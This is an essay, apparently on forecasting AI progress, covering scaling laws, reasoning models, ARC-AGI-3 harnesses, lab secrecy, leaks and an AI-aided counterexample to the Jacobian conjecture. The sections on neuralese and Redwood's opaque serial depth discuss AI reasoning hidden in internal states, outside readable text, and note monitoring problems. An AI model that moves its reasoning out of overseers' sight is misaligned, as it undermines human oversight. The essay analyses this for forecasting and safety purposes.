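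Even the forecast about the method needs some qualification, because step-level judges and tree search, two of the most prominent ideas in the earlier papers, turned out to be unnecessary for a strong reasoning model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly equalled o1 on AIME, with a paper explaining how it was made. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with simple automatic rewards, mainly for a correct final answer. A version trained this way without any worked examples improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME. DeepSeek had also tried step-level judges and tree search, and reported that neither worked well enough to keep.

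OpenAI has disclosed too little to show how closely o1's training resembled R1's. It said that it used large-scale reinforcement learning and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time spent on each answer. In van Doorn's thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), on a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, Jason Rute commented within minutes that the approach resembled methods that already worked for proving theorems. He made the connection after the announcement, when forecasting was much easier. By October 2024 it was clear that the method worked in at least one large model, and forecasters had only to estimate how soon other companies would copy it.

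### What the scaling laws predicted

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many language models and measured each one's loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they increased the model's size, its training data or its computing power. With the other two chosen well, the curve for computing power is roughly

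loss = (constant ÷ computing power)^0.05

Ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by 11 percent (a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89), and a hundred times as much reduces it by 21 percent. A reader could therefore estimate the loss of a model much larger than any that existed, more precisely than a single paper usually allows.

The paper's advice on how to spend the computing power held up less well. It implied that a developer with ten times the budget should train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) recounts how the later Chinchilla study found that a smaller model trained on much more text does better for the same budget. The Chinchilla results imply multiplying both model size and the amount of text by about 3.2. A forecaster who used the 2020 paper to predict the size of the best models would have overestimated it,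 although loss kept falling as the budget grew.

Loss was also a poor guide to which tasks a model could do, because it is an average over all the text a model predicts. Predicting most of that text requires spelling, grammar or common facts, so loss can fall without the model improving at a particular skill. Loss can also change little while a model gets much better at a long task, because small gains at each step compound. If a proof takes 20 steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 12 percent of such proofs. At 95 percent per step it completes 36 percent, and at 99 percent, 82 percent.

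Wei and colleagues raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 18 to 57 percent by changing only the prompt. The trained model, and therefore its training loss, stayed the same. Anyone predicting the score from the loss would have needed to know about a prompting technique that nobody had published in 2020.

Loss can also fall for years while models still do poorly on a given test. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that, as of March 2026, models without extra reasoning at answer time still did poorly on its 2019 puzzle test, despite growth in model size and data. Scores rose with reasoning models, which the 2020 curve did not cover.

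Companies can narrow this gap by measuring performance on a task directly. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Outsiders could check the final score but did not have the results from the smaller runs needed to make the forecast.

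### AI 2027 and reasoning without words

A paper's value as a warning is easier to judge when someone committed to a forecast based on it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains such a forecast. In its scenario, researchers at a fictional company make a breakthrough in March 2027 that lets their model reason in "neuralese", long strings of internal numbers instead of words.

The argument is based on a bottleneck in current models. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes several thousand numbers to the next. To continue a line of thought beyond the last layer, the model has to choose a token (a word or part of a word) and read it back in at the first layer. There are about 100,000 tokens to choose from, so each one carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits of information. The internal numbers could carry more than 1,000 times as much if they were sent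 back instead, though a model may not be able to use the extra capacity.

*AI 2027* cites a December 2024 paper by Shibo Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, as evidence that the idea can be implemented. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's final internal state back into its first layer. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut scored 97 percent on a logic test that required searching among many connections, compared with 78 percent for written reasoning. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34 percent and written reasoning scored 43 percent. The paper showed that the method was possible, but gave little evidence of whether it would help a model thousands of times larger.

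Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no leading laboratory had used the idea of passing internal states forward in its best models. They guessed that the gain was too small to justify the less efficient training. An ordinary model can train on every word of a sentence at once, because the whole sentence is known in advance. A model that passes internal states forward has to compute them one after another, which makes poor use of the hardware. The group expected this trade-off to look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would be on tasks where the model generates its own text anyway. They also described alternatives, including one in which models continue to reason mostly in honest English.

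Another obstacle, according to the Turing Post newsletter article *Latent reasoning AI thinking without words*, is that reasoning in internal states needs new training methods, while the reinforcement learning that companies use for reasoning models works naturally on tokens. The success of o1 and R1 may therefore have made text harder to replace, since companies have now built their training around it.

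Other forecasts varied widely. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was June 2027, but it drew on only 13 forecasters and gave an even chance that the date would fall outside September 2026 to September 2028. On the prediction site Manifold, traders in *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?* put the chance at 18 percent in February 2025 and 3 percent that December. The essay *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that models would still reason in text in 2027, but it also predicted broad agreement that language models were reaching a plateau, which is hard to reconcile with the progress of 2026.

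### Where latent reasoning stands now

*AI 2027* places the breakthrough in March 2027, which has not arrived, so the forecast could still come true. No frontier model with a public design has shifted to neuralese. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay that covers both sides, says that nobody has made a neuralese model work at scale despite considerable effort.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure any shift. Redwood, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, counts the longest chain of computing steps that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, the count is roughly

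layers × (4 × log₂ of the layer width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Writing more reasoning in words doesn't add to the depth, because each word interrupts the computation with something readable. If the same model took 1,000 reasoning steps in internal states instead of words, its depth would be about 8.6 million. Redwood finds that no open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000 and that depth has grown little in recent years. It would be surprised if any closed model had a depth above 34,000.

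Two recent releases are hard to classify. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly, passing internal states as well as text between rounds, so its depth is high by this measure. It is a different kind of model from the one in *AI 2027*, so whether it counts depends on how a forecaster words the question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, produces written reasoning that is much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. Redwood says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a large part of it. Outsiders can't determine the cause without information from OpenAI.

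Research on the idea has continued, including an August 2026 paper on a "full-bandwidth transformer" that could carry internal states through an entire text. Ordinary models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff find in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task a model can complete this way has doubled roughly every year. This trend makes some of the monitoring problems in *AI 2027* plausible even if the specific method it describes is never developed.

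### ARC-AGI-3, March to September 2026

In other cases the result arrives so soon that forecasters have little time to use the literature. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The score is capped slightly above the human level, and later levels count for more. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent on its hidden games. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

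In between, several groups published results on the 25 public games using harnesses, which are software that manages a model's memory, tools and instructions. Some harnesses had the model write a small program to simulate the game, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The table lists the groups' results alongside ARC Prize's own scores, including the 30.2 percent from its July page on Claude Opus 5.

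| Month, 2026 | Model | Conditions | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | hidden | 0.5% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.6 | Symbolica's harness | public | 36.1% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | writes a simulation of the game | public | 58.1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | hidden | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | keeps its reasoning, summarises old material | public | 38.3% |
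| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nvidia's harness | public | 85.1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tycho harness | public | 100% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | hidden | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | hidden | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own memory features | hidden | 99.9% |

*Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports the Symbolica result and a slightly better one from its own system. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports the first simulation result. The last two public scores come from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) and *Tycho* (2026).

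By May, a reader of preprints knew that GPT-5.5 could completely solve 15 of the 25 public games with the right support, although it scored only 0.4 percent under standard conditions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained part of the difference. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly.

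*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared different ways of playing the public games. The most consistent gains came from a better model or more reasoning, while requiring the model to write an executable simulation changed the score by between −7.7 and +4.1 points. If the model mattered more than the details of the harness, a better model might soon manage with less help from the harness.

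### Why the warning was easy to discount

ARC Prize had good reason to keep public games out of its official scores, since they are easier than the hidden ones and anyone building a harness can study them. In ARC Prize's own trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

Later results support that caution. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a system built around an open model. The system completed 143 of the 183 public levels but scored 16.53 on the hidden games of ARC Prize's competition. Harder games explain only part of this gap, because the competition allows just one graphics processor and nine hours in total, and the two figures measure different things.

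At the end of July, a careful reader could have made a rough estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 22 percent on the hidden games with the two settings changed. Under standard conditions, the model scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones, a ratio of 0.59. Multiplying the 38.3 percent it reached with the changed settings by that ratio gives the estimate. That would have been reasonable for the same model, but its successor scored 99.9 percent in September with similar memory features.

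TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, since the conditions differed. Under standard conditions the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a large gain. The score is squared, which exaggerates some of that gain. A model that completes every level scores 11 percent if it takes three times as many actions as a human, and 69 percent if it takes 1.2 times as many.

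ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. But with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize now thinks the best models are almost all-or-nothing, playing about as efficiently as people once they can solve a game. If that is right, scores can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, so extrapolating from early scores will tend to miss the jump.

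In the paper that introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation correctly predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as it said had happened with chain-of-thought and o1. Astra's notes contained a compact symbolic description of each game, much like the simulations in the earlier papers. ARC Prize saw this in the model's replays, which can't show whether OpenAI trained it on similar games or took the idea from those papers.

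The public evidence pointed in the right direction from May, about four months before Astra. Before then, it consisted mostly of a few games on which a harness had worked. Readers had a few months to notice this evidence, compared with years to notice the method behind reasoning models, though in that case they had no good way to predict when the result would come. Even in July, the papers did not show how well the next model would do on games it had never seen.

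### Promising methods that did not spread

Chain-of-thought looks like an obvious winner partly because other proposals that once looked as good have been forgotten. One was capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published in October 2017. Ordinary image networks detect an eye and a mouth well but can lose information about how they fit together. A capsule is a group of neurons that also represents a part's position and orientation, and capsules in one layer send their output to those in the next layer that agree with them. The design did very well on handwritten digits, especially overlapping ones. But reaching agreement takes several rounds of calculation, and the results on more complicated photographs were not competitive.

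Kolmogorov-Arnold networks attracted similar excitement in April 2024. They learn a separate curve for every connection, whereas an ordinary network learns a weight for each connection and applies a fixed function at each neuron. Ziming Liu and colleagues reported better accuracy with fewer parameters on small problems in mathematics and physics, but said that training was typically ten times slower. Three months later, Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of network using equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of computation. Ordinary networks did better on images, language and sound, and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks did better only at fitting formulas.

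Researchers still work on both designs, but no leading laboratory is known to use either in a general-purpose language model. The open models that Redwood compares are transformers or closely related designs.

Some proposed replacements for the transformer succeed only in part, and a forecaster who considers only whether the transformer will be replaced would miss them. Several groups have proposed more efficient substitutes for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each word to earlier ones. One of them, the DeltaNet, became practical for large models after a 2024 paper showed how to train it in parallel. A later version is now part of Kimi-K3, a large open model from China. A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that a major model would include DeltaNets would have been right, even though they have not replaced transformers so far.

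The advances in these histories all had earlier papers that look important now, but that is weak evidence of how likely a promising new paper is to lead to an advance. Suppose that over five years 500 lines of work produce equally promising early papers, and ten of those lines lead to a major advance. Someone looking back from the ten advances would find a precursor every time, even though each line had only a 2 percent chance of success, or an average of 0.4 percent a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have made a real count, but looking only at successes is misleading whenever failures greatly outnumber them.

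More evidence raises a line of research's chance of success only if that evidence is more common among successful lines than among the others. Suppose other groups reproduced the result on a much larger model for eight of the ten successful lines and 40 of the 490 others. A forecaster who considers only those 48 lines should give each a chance of 8 ÷ 48, or 17 percent. Chain-of-thought had this kind of support early because it worked best on large models, and anyone with access to one could try it by changing the prompt. Capsule networks and Coconut needed new training, and their early tests used small models or simple images.

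## What the leading laboratories do not publish, and what reaches the public by other routes

The papers that preceded o1 were public, but OpenAI did not reveal its experiments on how well their ideas worked together until it announced the model. Forecasters who rely on the literature therefore need to estimate how much the leading laboratories leave out and how old the published results are. They also have to judge the job advertisements, leaks and rumours that reach the public instead.

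### How little AI start-ups publish

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research practices, had earlier criticised the blood-testing company Theranos for making claims without publishing research to support them. The team identified 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, usually the person who did most of the work or led it.

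Of 317 AI unicorns, 166 (52.4 percent) had never led a paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. Together the companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, about one in a thousand. Sixteen companies accounted for 60 percent of the group's papers and 92 percent of its citations, and OpenAI received 39 percent of the citations. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers.

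The study leaves out much of what a forecaster would want to read. It covers only private companies, so it excludes Google and therefore Google DeepMind's papers. According to a *Science* news article reproduced in Roughly Daily's blog post *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, the study also did not track blog posts or technical reports, although many AI companies now announce their work that way. Nor does it count papers with company staff only in the middle of the author list. Most of the 317 companies do not train the most capable models, so a forecaster loses little if they publish nothing.

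The figures also do not show that secrecy is growing. The full collection has 2,077 papers and preprints. If the 950 for 2025 were counted by the same rule, nearly half of all the papers these companies have led came out that year. The share of one in a thousand also depends on a very broad definition of AI. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, and 950 would be about 0.4 percent of that, which is still very little. But a forecaster wants to know what share of their results the companies withhold, and a count of published papers cannot show that.

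Estimating that share would require a measure of how much research a company does, published or not. Page and Heston (2020), in *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, used job postings. They counted AI publications from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and the same companies' postings for researchers with machine-learning skills. From 2013 to 2019, the publication rate stayed roughly flat while postings rose more than sevenfold, so papers per posting fell by about 85 percent.

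Growing secrecy may explain this, but Page and Heston offer two other explanations. A smaller share of the research may have been suitable for publication, or each paper may have taken more work. They also acknowledge that job postings are an imperfect measure of research. The number of postings rises when more staff leave, or when recruiters add "machine learning" to the requirements of an existing job. LinkedIn data showed that the number of machine-learning researchers at the five companies grew by 27 percent in the year to June 2020. At that rate, it would have grown about fourfold in six years, and papers per researcher would have fallen by about three-quarters. Nobody knows whether growth was similar in the earlier years.

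The comparison ends three years before the release of ChatGPT, which gave companies a much stronger commercial reason to keep results private. After the release, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

### Missing details and late papers

A company can publish a long report about a model and still omit what a forecaster needs. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power and the effects after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The 2025 edition used some new criteria and scored several companies for the first time, so part of the fall may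 be due to these changes.

The United Nations University (UNU) reports in its summary of the AI Index that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their largest systems. Analytics Drift (2026) reports from the same index that developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code.

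These omissions make it hard to explain an improvement. A common estimate of the computing power used to train a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Outsiders need both numbers to estimate, using scaling laws, how much of a new model's improvement came from a larger training run rather than a better method. The difference matters for a forecast because rivals can copy a larger training run as soon as they can afford it, but they may need a year to rediscover a secret method.

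Some papers are published, but only after a delay. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had tightened its publication rules. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

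Other papers never appear. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that DeepMind blocked papers containing sensitive information about its Gemini models, or comparisons in which Gemini did badly. Those papers will still be missing from the literature after six months. DeepMind replied, according to Joshua Berkowitz's summary in *Shifting Tides*, that researchers learn early on from its rules what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The reply is compatible with the complaint, since a few papers on training methods may matter more to a forecaster than hundreds on other subjects.

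The laboratory's priorities have also changed. By July 2026 Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. If more of DeepMind's researchers work on products, its papers will become a poorer guide to what it can build, whether or not the embargo continues.

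### What a lag does to a forecast

Publication lag is the interval between a result being obtained and its being made public. Its effect depends on how fast the field moves. Suppose a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, doubles at regular intervals. Then

current level ÷ published level = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the measure doubles every four months and papers trail the best systems by six months, the ratio is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. When the newest papers describe systems that complete eight-hour tasks, the best systems would already be able to complete tasks of about 23 hours. The table gives the ratio for other cases.

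| Lag | Doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A constant publication lag does not distort the growth rate. If the lag is six months, a forecaster who plots published levels against publication dates will place each level six months late. The forecaster can correct this by using the date of the system tested instead.

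A changing lag is more harmful than a constant one. Suppose the lag grows from two months to six over a year, perhaps because a company has introduced an embargo. Papers at the end of the year describe systems only eight months newer than those described at the start. If progress doubles every four months, it appears fourfold, or 2^(8/4), when it was eightfold, or 2^(12/4), and the forecaster wrongly concludes that it has slowed.

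The formula does not work for test scores with a ceiling, which can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 scores did in 2026. A reader with six-month-old information would have missed nearly all of that rise.

### Models that nobody outside has used

Outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, so their papers also lag by however long the company held the model back. That delay may be getting longer, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article, which Axios published on 24 November, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. It also says that some people inside and outside the companies are discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use,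 or even to train new ones at all.

Mills bases this on more than two dozen unnamed sources. That is a large number for such a story, but readers can't tell how many had used the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues. People who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than those who don't. The claim "far more powerful" also comes without a test score, so a forecaster cannot convert it into months of progress.

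The companies' on-the-record replies support part of the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply confirms how capable the unreleased models are. Mills' examples of the models' power vary in quality. One is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which nobody had independently confirmed as of four days earlier.

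If the account is right, its effect on a forecast depends on how the question is worded. The question about reproducing ICLR papers by October 2027 requires a system that anyone can buy access to. More capable internal models make it more likely that a good enough system will exist by then, but longer delays before release make it less likely that anyone will be able to buy access to it. With a four-month doubling time, lengthening the delay from two months to eight would widen the gap between the best internal model and the best public one from a factor of 1.4 to 4.

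### System cards and outside tests

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (or model card), which describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A system card can include results that rarely appear in papers, such as how the model behaved when a tester tried to misuse it, or how it did on tasks taken from the company's own engineering work. But the card comes out too late to help forecasters predict the model it describes, and the company chooses the tests.

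Some model cards are also late and short on detail. In 2025 Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model publicly available. British lawmakers objected that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Readers could not tell from the card whether anyone independent had checked the results.

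Outside evaluators have less reason than a model's developer to overstate its abilities, and they can test rival models under the same conditions. Some get access before release, so their reports may be the first independent evidence of a new capability. But they depend on the developer for that access, and they may receive an early version or fail to bring out the model's full abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features than under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

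### Job postings, code strings and anonymous models

A company has to describe a job to fill it, so a job posting can reveal a plan a year or more before the company has anything to show. If an AI company advertised ten jobs for specialists in robot hands, that would be good evidence that it was starting work on robotics, but weak evidence that the work would succeed, because the company would still be looking for people to do it. Some postings describe jobs that the company never fills, or reuse the text of older advertisements.

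Code strings are names of unreleased models or features that users find in the code of an app, a website or a public repository. They suggest that someone at the company is preparing a launch, which may be days or weeks away. But the name may belong to an internal test, and companies rename or abandon products. Stray web pages can mislead in the same way. In March 2024 search engines briefly listed a page on OpenAI's website about "GPT-4.5 Turbo", but OpenAI never released a model with that name. It released its next major model, GPT-4o, two months later, and GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025.

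Companies also test unreleased models under invented names on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Unlike most other routes, this one lets outsiders try the model themselves. In late April 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there. Many users guessed correctly that it came from OpenAI, but some mistook it for GPT-5. It was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced about two weeks later.

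Guesses about a model's origin can also be wrong. In August 2024 some users thought that a model called "sus-column-r" was OpenAI's next reasoning model, but it was an early version of Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A highly ranked model may also differ from the one the public gets. The version of Meta's Llama 4 that ranked near the top in April 2025 was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download.

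### Staff posts and leaked documents

Employees know things that outsiders don't, but they often own shares in the company, want to attract recruits, or enjoy dropping hints. Their warnings need as much care as their boasts. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making models behave as intended, endorsed on X the view that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. He is well placed to judge this, but a forecaster can't infer from his endorsement what the next model will be able to do.

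Even insiders may not know what is coming. In May 2026 an OpenAI model helped researchers solve an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, said the prospect would have seemed laughable even a month before. If he is right, even candid staff could not have hinted at this advance six months ahead.

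A leaked document is usually more specific than a hint, and a forecaster can check its details against later events. But the company may have changed its plans since the document was written, and the document may be a forgery. A leaked draft announcement was still written to promote the company, even if the company did not mean to publish it yet.

### Q*, Strawberry and Claude Mythos

A rumour about a new model usually combines a claim that the project exists with claims about its release date and capabilities. Three well-known rumours were right that the project existed but much less reliable about the release date and capabilities.

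On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI reportedly saw a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") as a possible breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The only specific ability Reuters mentioned was solving mathematical problems at grade-school level, which it could not verify. The Verge cited a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

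The project was real. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" a week later, and Reuters reported the following summer that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. The original report gave no release date, and OpenAI released o1-preview almost ten months later.

The report was hard to use as a claim about capability. OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 solved 92 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so any breakthrough had to be in how the new system solved such problems, which the report did not explain. Many commentators guessed from the name that the system combined Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning, with the search algorithm A*. OpenAI has never confirmed this, and DeepSeek later built a comparable reasoning model without tree search. The rumour did usefully indicate that OpenAI was working on mathematical reasoning, but OpenAI had already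 published *Let's Verify Step by Step* on that subject six months earlier.

The Strawberry rumour was more detailed. In July 2024 Reuters described an internal OpenAI document about a project to improve its models' reasoning. One source compared the method to *STaR*, the 2022 technique of training a model on its own successful reasoning, so a forecaster could read the paper and see where the technique worked. Another source said OpenAI had tested a model that scored over 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, though Reuters could not determine whether this was Strawberry. When OpenAI announced o1 two months later, the full model, which was not yet released, scored 94.8 percent on MATH, consistent with the reported figure. The preview version that customers could use scored 85.5 percent.

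The document also described a model that would search the internet on its own to carry out "deep research". The first release of o1-preview could not browse the web, and OpenAI did not launch its deep research product until February 2025. Someone who expected Strawberry to arrive as a single release would have been right about the reasoning but would have predicted the research ability about five months too early. Posts on X did not help with the date either. After Altman posted a photograph of strawberries on 7 August, anonymous accounts predicted launches that month that did not happen.

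The 2026 leak about Claude Mythos was the most accurate of the three. In late March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable store of files. The draft described a model called Claude Mythos that did much better than the company's best public model at programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed almost at once that it was testing such a model with a few customers, and it announced Claude Mythos Preview less than two weeks after the story.

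When Anthropic announced the model, it gave access only to a small group of organisations so that they could prepare their defences, because the model could uncover serious security flaws, Anews reported in April. A careful reader might have expected this, since the draft had proposed starting with people who defend computer systems. The later description agreed with the draft that the model was strong in cybersecurity, but both came from Anthropic, so neither independently confirmed the other.

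These cases are famous partly because the projects turned out to exist, so they don't show how often such rumours are true. In each case, many outlets repeated one original report, and the repetition added almost no evidence.

Even a confirmed leak may change a forecast less than readers of the headlines might expect. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 60 percent chance that a company has a certain model, a 30 percent chance that the company will release it by June if it exists, and a 50 percent chance that it can do a particular task if it is released. The chance that the model is public by June and can do the task is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9 percent. A leak that confirms only that the model exists raises this to just 15 percent.

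### The counterexample on X

Sometimes a post contains the result itself. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, wrote on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false and gave a counterexample, which he had found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He had not posted a preprint.

The conjecture, which dates in its present form from 1939, concerns polynomial maps. These turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map always reverses the first. Alpöge's map takes a point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

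- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, which would have to send one point back to three. Anyone can check the three points by hand, and a computer algebra program can confirm the determinant in seconds.

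This made the post unusually easy to trust. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that someone had checked the result in Lean by the next morning in London. The mathematical discussion then continued largely in comments and blogs, as the table shows.

| Date, 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 |
| 19 July | Alpöge's post on X |
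| 20 July | An infinite family of counterexamples, and an online comment giving a geometric explanation |
| 23 July | A further geometric explanation |
| 30 July | A preprint with counterexamples in every dimension above two |
| 12 September | A preprint that reaches a counterexample by elementary methods |

Most of these dates come from the 30 July preprint, Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026). *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) reports that the comment of 20 July also came from someone using AI. Other preprints that built on the result had appeared by the end of the month. Someone who followed only arXiv therefore learned of the result days or weeks late, a short lag compared with DeepMind's embargo.

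A citation database may miss the discovery for longer. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites the X post as its source for the counterexample. A method that counts citations between papers would find the follow-up work but have no entry for the original result.

The longer delay was the 40 days between the release of Claude Fable 5 and the post. If Alpöge used the same version as the public, other people could have tried the problem in June. No publication policy caused this delay. A new model may have abilities that nobody notices until someone with the right knowledge asks the right question, so even tests run on the day of its release can underestimate it.

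The post was much weaker evidence of what Fable 5 can generally do. When Monash Lens published *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge had not disclosed his prompts or the model's output. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example. Without knowing how many other problems Alpöge tried, or how much he guided the model, nobody can estimate its success rate. Smithsonian Magazine also cites the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who says that finding one counterexample is a much smaller achievement than proving the conjecture would have been. The post's popularity, with more than 20 million views in two days, does not resolve either objection.

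Competition may encourage researchers to announce results early. In September 2026, OpenAI said its AI agents had solved a version of a famous problem about fluid flow. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted on social media about his work with Alpöge, Scientific American reported. In June, a group of 16 mathematicians had warned against announcing claims before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

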